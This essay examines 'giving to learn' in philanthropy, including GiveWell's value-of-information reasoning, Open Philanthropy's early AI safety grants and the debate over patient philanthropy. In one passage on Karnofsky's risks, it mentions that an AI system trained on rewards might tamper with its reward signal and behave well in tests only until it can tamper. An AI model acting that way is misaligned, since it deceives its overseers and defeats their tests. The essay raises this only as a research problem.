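# Early AI safety grants as a way for funders to learn

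## Giving to learn: how a grant can inform later grants

Giving to learn means making a grant, or offering to make one, partly to gain information. The idea matters most to foundations that have more money than they yet know how to spend well. They will probably understand their causes better in ten years than they do today, and some of that understanding comes only through giving. Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker, relied on the idea in 2015 when it began funding AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm.

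The argument began at GiveWell, a nonprofit that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar and recommends them to donors. In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were setting up a foundation, Good Ventures, and went to GiveWell for advice. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, the meeting led to GiveWell Labs, a joint project that could look into any cause, while GiveWell itself kept to proven global health charities. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

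### Now or later

A donor can grant money now, or invest it and grant more later. GiveWell compared these options in a December 2011 blog post, *Give now or give later?*, and found no clear answer. One reason to wait was that savings earn interest. Another was that GiveWell was young and might soon find better charities. But good opportunities can close, and there may be fewer cheap ways to save a life as the world gets richer. Giving also produces a return, because people who get help today are better able to help themselves and others later. GiveWell guessed that this return was higher than interest rates at the time.

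The post also argued that donors think harder and more realistically about where to give and what results to expect when their own money is at stake, and that they learn from this over time.

One reader was unconvinced, arguing that only three growth rates mattered: the interest on savings, the rate at which giving becomes more or less effective, and the social return on a gift. In the reader's view, these rates determine one best date to give, and the donor should give everything on that date, with borrowed money if the date is today. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, replied that the reader had left out what donors learn from giving today about giving later, which he called "the heart of the case for spreading one's giving out". If donors can learn from their grants, they have a reason to give a little now and keep the rest, which growth rates alone would not provide.

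Good Ventures planned to do roughly that. In *Key Questions for Every New Donor*, it put learning first among its reasons for starting to give, and said it would scale up "dramatically" as it became more confident that it could find outstanding opportunities.

### What a funder can learn from a grant

GiveWell's *Near-term grantmaking* set out three ways a funder can learn from a grant. A grant can give the funder better access to information, since an organisation tells a past supporter things it would not tell someone who was only evaluating it. It can pay directly for work that produces information, as with the $50,000 that went to Millions Saved, part of GiveWell's project on the history of philanthropy. Or it can serve as an experiment, in which the funder bets that a project will have a certain result and watches what happens.

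GiveWell was wary of experiments. It warned that finding out what a philanthropic project achieved is usually a major undertaking, and that a funder who does not commit to it can easily learn nothing. But it also meant to keep scrutiny in proportion to the size of a grant, and considered $50,000 too little to justify intensive follow-up. These policies conflict, because the small grants that a cautious funder makes in an unfamiliar field are the ones it will follow least closely. The funder therefore learns from them mainly through the access they provide and the work they pay for. GiveWell has since made follow-up more systematic, and now publishes "lookbacks" on selected grants. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* explains that lookbacks compare what GiveWell expected with what happened.

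GiveWell said it would lean towards making a learning grant even where it believed it could get the same access for free, because it wanted a reputation for dealing openly. Such a grant may be courteous and good long-term policy, but it buys goodwill rather than information, since GiveWell would have learned the same things without it.

By the end of 2013, more of GiveWell's readers and staff wanted to save their donations for a better year. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, a staff member, argued against this in *Some considerations against saving for next year*. Telleen-Lawton agreed that donors would know more later, but wrote that GiveWell's research had improved only because early gifts to its recommended charities gave it legitimacy. If everyone had waited for better research, the research might not have improved. Telleen-Lawton conceded that this effect was fading as GiveWell became established.

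The post also described the best case for saving that its author could think of. GiveWell had taken the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, off its list for one specific reason, which a large net distribution due within the year could remove. A donor could sensibly hold money until the results came in, because the distribution would go ahead whether or not that donor gave. Waiting works badly, however, for knowledge that exists only because somebody made a grant.

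In May 2014, GiveWell's *The importance of committing to causes* described how a funder can learn by committing to a cause before looking for specific grants. GiveWell had originally planned for GiveWell Labs to gather information on possible grants first and choose among them afterwards, but this produced little. When it asked experts about the best giving opportunities, they often replied that the question was too broad. When it asked narrower questions, it found organisations that wanted more money in general, but few cases where a grant would clearly allow a particular promising project to go ahead. So GiveWell reversed the order. It picked a cause, announced that it wanted to fund work there, and saw who came forward, which meant that much of the learning happened before it made any grant.

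Criminal justice reform was the first real trial of giving to learn. After GiveWell told the political scientist Steven Teles that it wanted to make some initial grants, he quickly put it in touch with two researchers who were seeking funding, Mark Kleiman and Angela Hawken. The relevant team at the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large American nonprofit, was also seeking funding, though this had not come up in its first conversation with GiveWell. Hawken later brought GiveWell a short-lived opportunity to study the effects of a change in marijuana policy in Washington state.

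GiveWell had a similar experience with labour mobility, the cause of letting more people move abroad for work. It had already interviewed Michael Clemens, an economist of migration, but had not heard of anything to fund. Clemens proposed projects, one of them his own research, only after GiveWell said that it intended to fund work in the area. At that point he also offered to introduce GiveWell to someone who might leave a job to work on the problem but did not want this widely known.

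GiveWell suggested that people hesitate to ask for money until they see a specific interest, partly because they fear looking unsuccessful if they ask and fail. It also suggested that they put off working out a proposal until they see a way to get it funded, which is rational because funders want different things. In a comment on the post, Robert Wiblin added that experts don't want their advice to look like a sales pitch, and will let it look like one only if a request is likely to succeed. He also pointed out that a funder who must commit to a cause in order to learn about it has to make a high-stakes choice with little information.

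Karnofsky saw GiveWell's whole project as research into the best causes, with grants as one of its tools. Some readers suggested that a funder that cared about information would pay for research into which causes are best, whereas GiveWell was mostly funding direct work. Karnofsky disagreed because commissioned studies could take years to yield anything usable, and keeping the researchers' work in line with GiveWell's questions would take up staff hours, which Karnofsky called "our scarcest resource".

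The reply is convincing about what there is to fund in this field, since a study can hardly list proposals that nobody will write until a funder offers money. It is much less convincing about whether the funded work succeeds, because a funder can meet every capable person in a field and still not know if any of them will achieve anything. The evidence is also thin, because GiveWell was judging its own method from memory and could not check who would have come forward without the prospect of funding.

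### The value of information

The value of information is how much a funder can expect what it learns to improve a later decision. GiveWell's *How Do You Value Information?* illustrates this with the choice of a coffee shop. Someone who will buy a cup near the office every day for a year may do well to try all five local shops first. A weekend visitor would be wasting time doing so, because they have no later decisions to improve.

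In a hypothetical example, a funder has $100 million. A known option yields 1 unit of good per $1 million. A new field has a 30% chance of yielding 3 units per $1 million and otherwise yields nothing, so it averages 0.9 units per $1 million. With no further information, the funder picks the known option and gets 100 units.

Now let the funder first put $5 million into the new field, and suppose that this grant produces a signal, favourable or unfavourable, that is right 80% of the time. A favourable signal can come about in two ways. Either the field is good and the signal is right (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24), or the field is bad and the signal is wrong (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). The total probability is 0.38. Having seen a favourable signal, the funder should put the chance that the field is good at 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, up from 30%. Each $1 million there is now worth about 1.9 units, so the remaining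 $95 million should go to the new field. After an unfavourable signal the chance drops to about 10%, and the funder stays with the known option. The average yield on each remaining $1 million is therefore

(0.38 × 1.895) + (0.62 × 1) = 1.34 units,

and the expected total is 95 × 1.34, plus 4.5 from the grant itself, or 131.8 units.

If the signal is worthless, the funder puts the $95 million into the known option whatever happens and ends with 95 + 4.5 = 99.5 units, so the grant has lost half a unit. A signal can be worthless without being pure noise. With these numbers, a signal that is right less than about 54% of the time could never make the new field look better than the known option, so the funder would ignore it.

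The loss stays at half a unit however rich the funder is, but the benefit grows by 0.34 units for every $1 million the funder still has to allocate.

| Funder's total | Units without the $5m grant | Units with it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6m | 6 | 5.8 | −0.2 |
| $10m | 10 | 11.2 | +1.2 |
| $100m | 100 | 131.8 | +31.8 |
| $1,000m | 1,000 | 1,337.8 | +337.8 |

This is why the argument appeals to large foundations in their early years. But it depends on the funder still having the money when the signal arrives. If the funder had already given $60 million to the known option, the signal could redirect only $35 million, and the gain would shrink from 31.8 units to 11.4. The same calculation that supports making a $5 million grant also supports holding back the other $95 million until the results are in. This is close to patient philanthropy, whose advocates want some donors to invest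 now and give much later.

### GiveWell's information grants

GiveWell now makes calculations of this kind for real grants. In *How does research affect philanthropy?*, Dan Brown, a GiveWell programme officer, worked through the calculation for a $2 million study. GiveWell measures programmes against cash given to very poor households. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the study will persuade it to move $10 million a year, for ten years, from a programme 10 times as good as cash to one 11 times as good. The study could therefore influence $100 million, which Brown called the "size of the prize". After adjustments for the 30% chance and for discounting later years, the expected improvement is worth about $24 million in cash transfers. That is about 12 times what the study costs, so the study is about 12 times as good as cash, a little better than either programme.

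The result depends on the guesses. If the 30% is lowered to 20%, the study's value falls to about 8 times cash, which is worse than funding the existing programme. In *Valuing Information as a Philanthropic Funder*, Brown, Salisbury and Ball (2025) treat the calculation as one input to a decision and stress that research has a high opportunity cost because it leaves less money for programmes.

Some studies have been worth many times that cost. GiveWell spent $4 million on a trial of New Incentives, which gives Nigerian families cash when they vaccinate their infants. The effect on full vaccination was 1.7 times GiveWell's previous best guess, and more than $100 million in further grants followed. GiveWell also contributed $250,000 to a trial of No Lean Season, a seasonal migration programme run through a microfinance organisation. The trial found no effect on migration in 2017, and in 2018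 it found a much smaller effect than earlier trials had. Brown estimated that without this trial, GiveWell would probably have sent the programme $5 million a year.

In 2025 GiveWell made 18 grants, totaling about $39 million, specifically to inform later funding decisions, according to its *Podcast Episode 26* (2026). That is close to a tenth of the $427 million in giving it directed that year, as reported in its *Metrics Report 2025*. For example, GiveWell supported Fortify Health, which helps Indian mills add iron to wheat flour, but did not know how much of this flour people ate. It paid the research firm IDinsight $50,538 for a pilot survey in July 2025 and $276,986 for a larger one in October, and in January 2026 it renewed its support for Fortify Health with $10.2 million.

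Fortify Health reported that the survey cut the estimate of flour eaten per person from 191 grams a day to 132. Each person was getting less iron than GiveWell had assumed, but each tonne of flour was reaching more people, which partly made up for this. GiveWell used the findings in deciding on the renewal, though they were probably not decisive. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 30* attributes the renewal to Fortify Health's record of growing from seven mills to 125 in three years, at about half the expected cost per person. The survey could still have been worth paying for, because if it had shown that people ate very little of the flour, GiveWell would have had reason to reconsider a grant about thirty times the survey's cost.

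Survey results did help to stop a grant for rice fortification. In March 2025 GiveWell gave the World Food Programme about $45,000 to keep its staff in the Indian state of Bihar for three months, and put the chance of a larger grant at 50%. Surveys in two other states, West Bengal and Madhya Pradesh, then suggested that fortified rice was already better than GiveWell had thought, which left less for the programme to improve. GiveWell's *World Food Programme* explains that GiveWell then gave further funding in Bihar a lower priority. The Indian government later paused its support for fortified rice altogether. GiveWell had already made most of its 2024 grant in the other two states conditional on evidence. GiveWell's *Nutrition International* describes that grant, which provided $760,000 at the start and a further $4.7 million only if a baseline evaluation showed that the rice was poor enough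 to make the programme worthwhile.

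## Open Philanthropy's case for starting AI safety grants in 2015 and 2016

### How much to give each year

In 2015 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz had several billion dollars to give away and wanted to give most of it within their lifetimes. Open Philanthropy, which advised them, had to decide how much to recommend each year, and how good a grant had to be to justify making it instead of saving the money. GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) set out Open Philanthropy's answer. Total giving for the year would stay below 5% of the available capital, and each grant had to look significantly better than giving the same amount in cash to some of the world's poorest people, as the charity GiveDirectly does.

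American private foundations must pay out at least 5% a year, so this was a low rate for a large funder. It was also roughly what Tuna and Moskovitz could expect their investments to earn after inflation, which meant their capital would hold steady. Open Philanthropy planned to raise the percentage as its staff grew and got better at finding grants.

The cap left most of the money for the staff to allocate later, with better information. A funder that gives away 5% of its remaining capital every year will have about 60% of its original capital after ten years if its investments earn nothing, and almost all of it if they earn 5% a year.

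In these years, though, the cap did not limit Open Philanthropy's giving, because staff time was scarcer than money. Karnofsky (2016), in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, put the grants Open Philanthropy had finished investigating at under $20 million for 2015 and over $100 million for 2016, and total giving was still well below the budget.

Open Philanthropy chose cash transfers as its benchmark because they could absorb very large sums at any point in the next couple of decades, so a grant that did less good per dollar was not worth making. GiveWell assumed that a dollar was worth about 100 times as much to a recipient of GiveDirectly's cash transfers as to the average American, so a grant that mainly helped Americans had to produce more than $100 of benefit per dollar.

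Nobody could confidently make such an estimate for AI safety, but early grants there did not need one. When Open Philanthropy was new to a cause and made a grant mainly to learn, it did not compare the grant with cash transfers. In causes it knew a little better, such as criminal justice reform, grants had to be at least competitive with cash transfers. Evan Gaensbauer asked in a reader comment how cash transfers could serve as a benchmark for work on global catastrophes, and guessed that Open Philanthropy would make grants there to learn.

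A funder could abuse this exemption by describing any weak grant as a learning grant. Open Philanthropy reduced this risk by staying out of causes where it saw no plausible path to grants much better than cash, and the 5% cap limited the total cost of its mistakes.

### The last dollar

At the end of 2016, Karnofsky kept the 5% budget but reconsidered the benchmark. Money that a funder saves today adds to what it gives at the end, when it is using up its capital, so a grant today should do at least as much good as the last dollar the funder gives. In 2015, the staff had assumed that the last dollar would do about as much good as a cash transfer. On that assumption, Good Ventures had good reason to give to GiveWell's top charities immediately, since GiveWell estimated that most of them were 3 to 7 times as good as cash transfers.

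Karnofsky now guessed that Open Philanthropy's last dollar would do more good than it would at those charities. Open Philanthropy might come to believe that helping future generations or animals mattered far more than it had assumed. An outstanding cause, such as AI safety or preventing pandemics, might become able to use billions of dollars. Or something unforeseen might turn up.

As a rough illustration, Karnofsky gave each of these four possibilities an independent 10% chance of leading to a use of money five times as good as GiveWell's top charities. The chance that none of them does is 0.9⁴, or about 65.6%, which leaves a 34.4% chance that at least one does. If the saved money is worth nothing otherwise, its expected value is 0.344 × 5 = 1.72 times the value of giving it to the top charities today.

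The four possibilities are unlikely to be independent. Someone who becomes convinced that future generations matter enormously will also be more inclined to see AI safety as an outstanding cause. This correlation lowers the chance that at least one of the four comes true, and the table shows how much this matters. The last column assumes that if none of them comes true, the money goes to cash transfers that are a fifth as good as the top charities.

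| Assumption | Chance of at least one | Value if otherwise worthless | Value if otherwise given as cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent 10% chances | 34% | 1.72 | 1.85 |
| Two of the four always go together | 27% | 1.36 | 1.50 |
| All four always go together | 10% | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Four independent 5% chances | 19% | 0.93 | 1.09 |

*Giving to GiveWell's top charities today = 1.*

The conclusion holds if two of the possibilities always occur together, but not if all four do. A perfect correlation across all four is unlikely, but some correlation is plausible because the same few people would be judging all of them. Karnofsky worried that unconventional work might look so cost-effective only "because I'm misguided in a fundamental way". The probabilities and the multiplier matter just as much. Halving the probabilities makes saving about as good as giving now, and if the new use were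 three times as good as the top charities instead of five, the 1.72 would fall to 1.03. None of these numbers came from data, and the illustration leaves out both investment returns and whatever the world loses while the money is unspent.

Karnofsky recommended that Good Ventures give the top charities $50 million, about the same as the year before, rather than base the amount on the estimate. Following the estimate would mean giving as little as possible or as much as possible, depending on the result, and the difference could exceed $100 million a year. Charities and other donors could not plan if Good Ventures switched between the two whenever its advisers changed their minds.

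AI safety was one of the causes Open Philanthropy might want to save money for. Karnofsky had not yet seen many opportunities to fund it, but he thought that within several years transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, might look more clearly imminent. There might then be billions of dollars' worth of useful work to fund, partly because Open Philanthropy was already helping to build up the people and organisations who could do it. AI safety was therefore a reason to save most of the money but spend some immediately on building up the field.

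### The case for AI in May 2016

In May 2016, Karnofsky explained in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why AI would be a major priority that year. Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, neglectedness, and tractability (how much good extra work could do).

Karnofsky's case for the importance of AI began with his estimate that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. He was more confident that the chance was at least 1%. He predicted that progress in AI would mostly do good, but thought people might misuse such a powerful technology or lose control of a system that was pursuing the wrong goal. Either could cause a global catastrophe. Given these stakes, he argued, even a 10% chance made AI more important than any of the American policy causes that Open Philanthropy had looked at.

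The cause also looked neglected. Elon Musk had paid for most of the Future of Life Institute's grant programme for AI safety research, which Open Philanthropy had co-funded in 2015. He was now concentrating on OpenAI, then a new nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other private funder of that size.

The case was weakest on tractability, because few grants were ready to fund. Karnofsky normally preferred causes with many such grants, because staff time was scarcer than money. He made an exception for AI and described the decision as a bet of senior staff time more than of funding. Open Philanthropy might not find any very large grants that year, but the sooner its staff understood the field, the sooner they could give well. They planned to review the decision in about a year.

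Much of the work was talking to people. Over a couple of months, the staff asked 35 AI researchers they did not already know well for a conversation, and 25 agreed. They also worked with technical advisers on which research problems to fund and on AI timelines, and looked for past cases of philanthropists helping a technical field grow.

This was an investment in learning, made mostly through salaries and attention. The 2015 policy had treated grants as a way to learn about a new cause, but in AI, Open Philanthropy did a good deal of its learning before it had much to fund. Grants still had a role, since Karnofsky argued later that year that moving quickly and giving substantially was the fastest practical way to build the staff and thinking needed for better decisions.

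### Learning and building a field

Karnofsky also wanted to start early because fields grow slowly, a reason that did not depend on learning anything from the grants. Researchers need years of training, and organisations need steady support long before anyone can say what they have achieved. By this reasoning, preparing for a technology that might arrive in 20 years was already urgent. He thought a larger field could prove valuable even if the particular projects Open Philanthropy funded did not.

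The two reasons favour different kinds of grant. A funder that mainly wants to learn should make small grants and see the results before committing to more. Building a field requires reliable support for years, because students will not specialise in it, and professors will not take them on, if funding may end after the first disappointing result.

Learning also helps a funder find out whether its savings will have a good use, while field building can create that use. Suppose early grants raised from 10% to 15% the chance that there will be an outstanding cause able to absorb billions of dollars. In Karnofsky's illustration, the chance of at least one excellent use would rise from 34% to 38%, and the value of a saved dollar would rise from 1.72 to 1.90 times that of a dollar given to GiveWell's top charities. For a funder with $1 billion in savings, this gain would be worth as much as giving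 those charities about $180 million, even if the funder learned nothing from the grants.

In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Daniel Dewey (2017), Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI, pointed out that nobody can run several experiments on the long-term future of civilisation and see which one works best. Open Philanthropy planned to track the growth of the field instead, although Dewey was not certain that growth was the right aim. A funder that tracks growth can learn a lot from its grants about how to attract researchers without learning whether their research makes AI safer.

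The balance between the two reasons also varied within AI safety. For technical research, Dewey believed university departments already had people with the right skills, so money could expand the field directly. Open Philanthropy was much less sure how to build a field of AI strategy, the study of how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI. It did not know where to find suitable people, and made a few experimental grants to see who would do productive work. Those grants are a much clearer case of giving to learn than the grants for technical research.

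### Risks that Karnofsky saw

Karnofsky had long taken seriously the argument that AI would change so much before it became transformative that technical work done in 2016 would be irrelevant. The 20-year estimate weakened this argument, because methods have less time to change if transformative AI comes soon. Conversations about specific problems weakened it further. One such problem is that a system that learns by maximising a reward signal might tamper with the signal instead of doing its task, and might behave well in tests only because it is not yet capable enough to tamper. Researchers could start on this problem without knowing exactly what future systems would look like.

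The worry was partly justified. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that a lack of talent and strategic clarity limited the organization's early AI grantmaking. Its staff concluded only in early 2025 that the main bottlenecks in technical AI safety were funding and talent, and no longer a lack of useful research directions. They attributed the change to better AI systems, which let researchers run more useful experiments. This suggests that some technical work did have to wait for the technology, though the field still needed trained people once it was available.

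Funding could also do harm by attracting attention to AI risk. Karnofsky thought that publicity had already led to exaggerated media coverage, and feared that more of it would bring premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject. People with grants to study misuse would have an incentive to make their topic as prominent as possible. But Karnofsky argued that AI risk had already received so much attention that premature regulation was a danger whether or not Open Philanthropy got involved. Open Philanthropy could help by funding careful analysis of whether governments should step in, even if the analysts advised against it for the foreseeable future.

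The reply is reasonable, but the danger complicates the idea that a small grant is a cheap way to learn. A $100,000 grant risks only $100,000 of the funder's money, but the publicity may do much more harm to the funder and the field. Karnofsky acknowledged later in 2016 that a grant is a form of communication. Open Philanthropy's support for Fed Up, a campaign on American monetary policy, had drawn unfounded speculation about its motives even though it had published its reasons in detail.

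Karnofsky also worried about an echo chamber. Open Philanthropy's closest technical advisers and many of its contacts in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources, already believed AI risk was important. The conversations with outside researchers were partly a check on this, and the staff made a particular effort to find sceptics. They met fewer than they expected and became slightly more optimistic about the cause.

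The conversations were a weaker check than you would expect from their number. Most of the researchers had not thought much about AI risk, so their general approval is little evidence of whether the argument was right. A few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk. Making grants to learn can also worsen an echo chamber, because the people who talk most freely to a funder are often its grantees, who have good reason to want it to stay interested.

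### Spending and standards since 2016

Open Philanthropy's giving grew quickly after 2016. In its annual review for 2023, it reported giving more than $750 million that year, nearly double its total two years earlier.

Open Philanthropy had meanwhile raised its standard for AI safety grants. In late 2022, after a fall in Meta's share price, it paused most new commitments in AI safety and other causes aimed at the long-term future. It then ranked its recent grants in these causes and chose a cut-off it could afford to maintain. Grants making up only about 55% of the money it had given over the previous 18 months would have met that cut-off. In theory, the staff preferred to compare each grant with the value of the last one they would ever make, but they didn't trust their estimates of that value enough to act on them.

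Agreement on such numbers would be hard to reach anyway. Open Philanthropy wrote in October 2024 that it had no institutional view on AI and that its programme staff often disagreed. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving described its general standard as moving money between causes until an extra dollar does about as much good in each. But it planned to give these comparisons less attention as its budgets grew, because many of its best grants had gone to organisations it first had to help create.

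Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. The technical AI safety portion rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The acceleration seems to have surprised the funder, which had warned in its March letter that AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026.

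Coefficient Giving was in a hurry mainly because transformative AI might arrive within the next few years and a wave of new donors might soon enter the field. Organisations need time to hire and expand before they can use much larger sums, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Staff time is still the main constraint, as it was in 2016, but Coefficient Giving now investigates grants more quickly. For example, 12 days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute.

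The same policy change has reached global health. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) called that year's increase a one-off surge. Four months later, Reid (2026) announced billions more in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*. Good Ventures had long wanted to spend faster, and Coefficient Giving (2025) reported that its available assets had grown by roughly 50% since the end of 2023. Reid also expected other funders to arrive, after which saving a life would cost more.

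In 2016 Karnofsky expected the staff to find better uses for money over time, which made the last dollar look valuable and favored holding money back. But if many other donors are about to fund the best opportunities, the last dollar will do less good, and by the same reasoning a funder should give more before they arrive.

Coefficient Giving does not now include learning from grants among its reasons for moving quickly. In an interview in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna explained that AI safety had come to feel urgent after years of watching AI progress and trusting the colleagues closest to the work. Those colleagues may have learned a lot from making grants, but people could see AI progress without making any. Tuna also regretted the delay in addressing lead poisoning, which irreversibly harms children's brains. Open Philanthropy identified it as a possible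 focus in 2019 but was slow to act, partly because it decided to wait for more data and research.

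## The case for waiting, and what short AI timelines do to it

Philip Trammell, an economist who worked at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, has made the best-known case for patient philanthropy. He thinks donors should consider investing their money for longer than a human lifetime. Good Ventures has a shorter timeline, because it wants to give away most of its money while its founders are alive.

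### Why a patient donor would wait

In *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Trammell began by saying that American shares had returned over 7% a year after inflation for a century. At that rate, money doubles about every ten years and grows roughly a thousandfold in a hundred years.

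Doing good may also get more expensive, because helping people takes more money as they get richer. But Trammell (2018), in *RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later*, argued that investment returns normally outpace this increase because ordinary investors are impatient. RPTP, or the rate of pure time preference, is how much people discount their own future welfare simply because it is in the future.

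Suppose the cost of producing a given amount of welfare rises by 5% a year. Perfectly patient investors would accept a return of 5%, since $1.05 next year would buy them as much welfare as $1 today. Investors who value next year's welfare 2% less than this year's will want about 7%. A donor who cares equally about people whenever they live can earn that 7% and do about 2% more good by giving a year later. This advantage compounds, so after 35 years the donor can do about twice as much good.

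The cost of helping the very poor may rise faster than this while their countries catch up with rich ones. Trammell replied that catching up cannot last forever. Assuming 4.4% returns and 2% growth, he calculated that a donor who waited 279 years would do more good by giving to ordinary investors in rich countries than by giving to the world's poorest people today. By then, the investors would be about 250 times richer and the fund about 165,000 times larger. He used the example only to show that catch-up growth cannot defeat the argument for waiting over a long enough period, and did not recommend such a gift.

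Trammell thought the argument for waiting would most likely fail if people were not impatient and discounted the future only because it is uncertain. Governments may also seize a long-lived fund, or its trustees may drift from the founder's aims. After a quick look at old foundations and religious orders, Trammell tentatively put the combined risk at half a percent a year. If it were higher than investors' rate of impatience, the gain from waiting would disappear.

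Trammell gave learning even more weight than growth. In 2018 he wrote that learning "should swamp all else", because nobody had a good way to forecast the long-run effects of charity, and attempts to do good seemed about as likely to do harm. In the 2020 interview he argued more from experience, noting that within a few decades donors had changed their minds about randomised trials, the welfare of farmed animals and the importance of the distant future. He saw no reason to think they would stop. He also expected better times to spend the money to come, such as during the writing of a constitution that would last for centuries.

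The 2018 claim is too strong to guide a foundation, since a donor who believed it would have no reason to fund anything but research. The milder claim that donors will know more later is hard to deny, but it matters a great deal how they will learn it.

### Lessons that come free and lessons that need grants

A donor who waits can learn a lot from the rest of the world about AI timelines (when transformative AI is likely to arrive), which dangers are real, and which problems governments have taken on. Economists will run trials and AI companies will release new systems whether or not the donor makes a grant. But GiveWell would not have seen Michael Clemens's proposals by waiting, because he made them only after it offered money. A funder also has to make grants to learn how its own grantees perform and whether its staff are good at choosing them.

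Funders who wait can learn some lessons for free, but only because other funders paid for them. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) finds that, in the simplest cases of a theoretical model, patient funders give nothing at first and impatient ones pay for everything. The patient funders could then study the results, but only if there are other funders and they publish their failures as well as their successes. Telleen-Lawton made a similar objection to saving in 2013.

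When a reader asked Trammell why donors should wait instead of funding research into where to give, he agreed that such research might be better than waiting, and edited his post to say that its argument did not apply to research funding. But he did not see many good openings for funding it. His own institute still had unspent cash while it decided which economists to hire.

In 2020 he added that research is urgent only if it could change when the donor spends the money. If a project takes 20 years and will only affect a choice a century away, the donor should start it in year 80, when the fund can pay for much more of it. A funder that expects to spend most of its money on AI safety within ten years has little room to postpone research on how to spend it.

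### Nearsighted work and its exceptions

In an essay from the mid-2010s, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, applied similar reasoning to people's work. He compared working on a distant risk to being nearsighted. Someone might spend a decade making a certain kind of AI safer, then discover that another danger was greater, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done early had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

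Ord made exceptions for work that sets the direction of later efforts, lastingly improves an organisation, or increases the resources available later. An hour spent recruiting people early might lead to a hundred hours of work. Some research also has to be done in sequence, but Ord was less sure how many years early it needed to start.

These exceptions cover most of what Open Philanthropy wanted from its first AI grants. Field building increases later resources, and giving to learn helps set direction. Ord accepted that some early technical research could be worthwhile for the same reasons, because it might show whether a risk was credible or make the subject respectable in universities. On this view, a funder should judge an early research grant mainly by its effect on later work.

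Ord later added a point from the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt that if a danger arrives sooner than expected, few people will have worked on it, so each piece of early work will have mattered more. This is a reason to do some direct work early as a hedge. Ord was writing when surveys of experts gave a median date of 2040 to 2050 for roughly human-level AI, which left 25 to 35 years to do the work in the right order.

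### The price of a free signal

The hypothetical funder with $100 million could expect 131.8 units of good after making a $5 million learning grant. Suppose the funder waits instead, and the same signal, right 80% of the time, arrives free. The funder can then allocate the whole $100 million at 1.34 units per $1 million and expect 134 units.

Waiting is better by 2.2 units, about 1.6% of 134, so the learning grant is better only if waiting for the free signal reduces the money's value by more than about 1.6%, after counting investment returns. The 2.2-unit gap is the same for funders of any size, so a much smaller percentage loss would justify the grant for a large funder.

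| Funder's total | Units with the $5m grant | Units with a free signal | Cost of delay that makes them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 11.2 | 13.4 | 16% |
| $100m | 131.8 | 134 | 1.6% |
| $1,000m | 1,337.8 | 1,340 | 0.16% |

The only delay that counts is the extra time the free signal takes. If the grant produces its signal in two years and the free signal takes three, making the grant saves one year. On Trammell's figures, a year's delay adds about 2% to the good the money can do, so the funder should wait for the free signal. If investments earn 5% a year while good opportunities lose 8% of their value, a year's delay reduces that good by about 3%, and the $100 million funder should make the grant.

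For waiting to be better, the free signal also has to be nearly as accurate as the one from the learning grant. If it is right less than about 78% of the time, the learning grant is better even when delay does no harm. That accuracy is hard to achieve in AI safety, where much of what a funder wants to know concerns particular people and organisations.

### If the decisive period is near

Trammell counts some grants as investments because fundraising and some kinds of movement building turn money today into more money or labour later, sometimes at a better rate than the stock market. But he warned that the new recruits must also be willing to save, rather than spend everything the following year. He also warned that a movement often attracts people who would have done something similar without it, which makes the return lower than it looks.

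He made a larger concession about AI, agreeing that if transformative AI was likely within the next decade, donors had an important and fleeting chance to spend and should take it. If it was further off, he thought the answer was unclear, partly because AI might also raise investment returns or create better uses for money. The case for spending soon rests on grants that could reduce the risk of extinction. The risk by itself makes little difference, since a 1% annual risk that nobody can reduce takes only about one percentage point off the return to saving.

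Short AI timelines also weaken the case for giving to learn. Suppose the $100 million funder makes the learning grant, but the decisive period may arrive before the signal and make the remaining $95 million worthless. If the chance of this is above about 25%, the funder does better by spending everything on the known option immediately. If the remaining money would still do half as much good in the decisive period, the threshold rises to about 40%. How fast to spend therefore depends heavily on what money will be worth once powerful AI exists.

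### Two models of AI safety spending

Around 2021, Michael Dickens built a simple model of whether to fund AI safety research now or wait, in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* In the model, all AI safety donors act as one and decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend on research, while the rest earns a return. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, arrives at an unknown date. If the donors have paid for enough research by then, humanity survives and they get some value from their remaining money; otherwise, everyone dies. Nobody knows in advance how much research is enough.

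If the median arrival date for AGI is 2050, spending under the model's best schedule rises to about 3% of capital a year as 2050 approaches, then falls if AGI has still not arrived. The model assumes that money can buy research instantly and at any scale, which removes one of the main reasons to start early. Dickens also tried a version in which people could spend their time recruiting others, with a 20% annual return. The best plan in that version was to do nothing but recruit until 2050.

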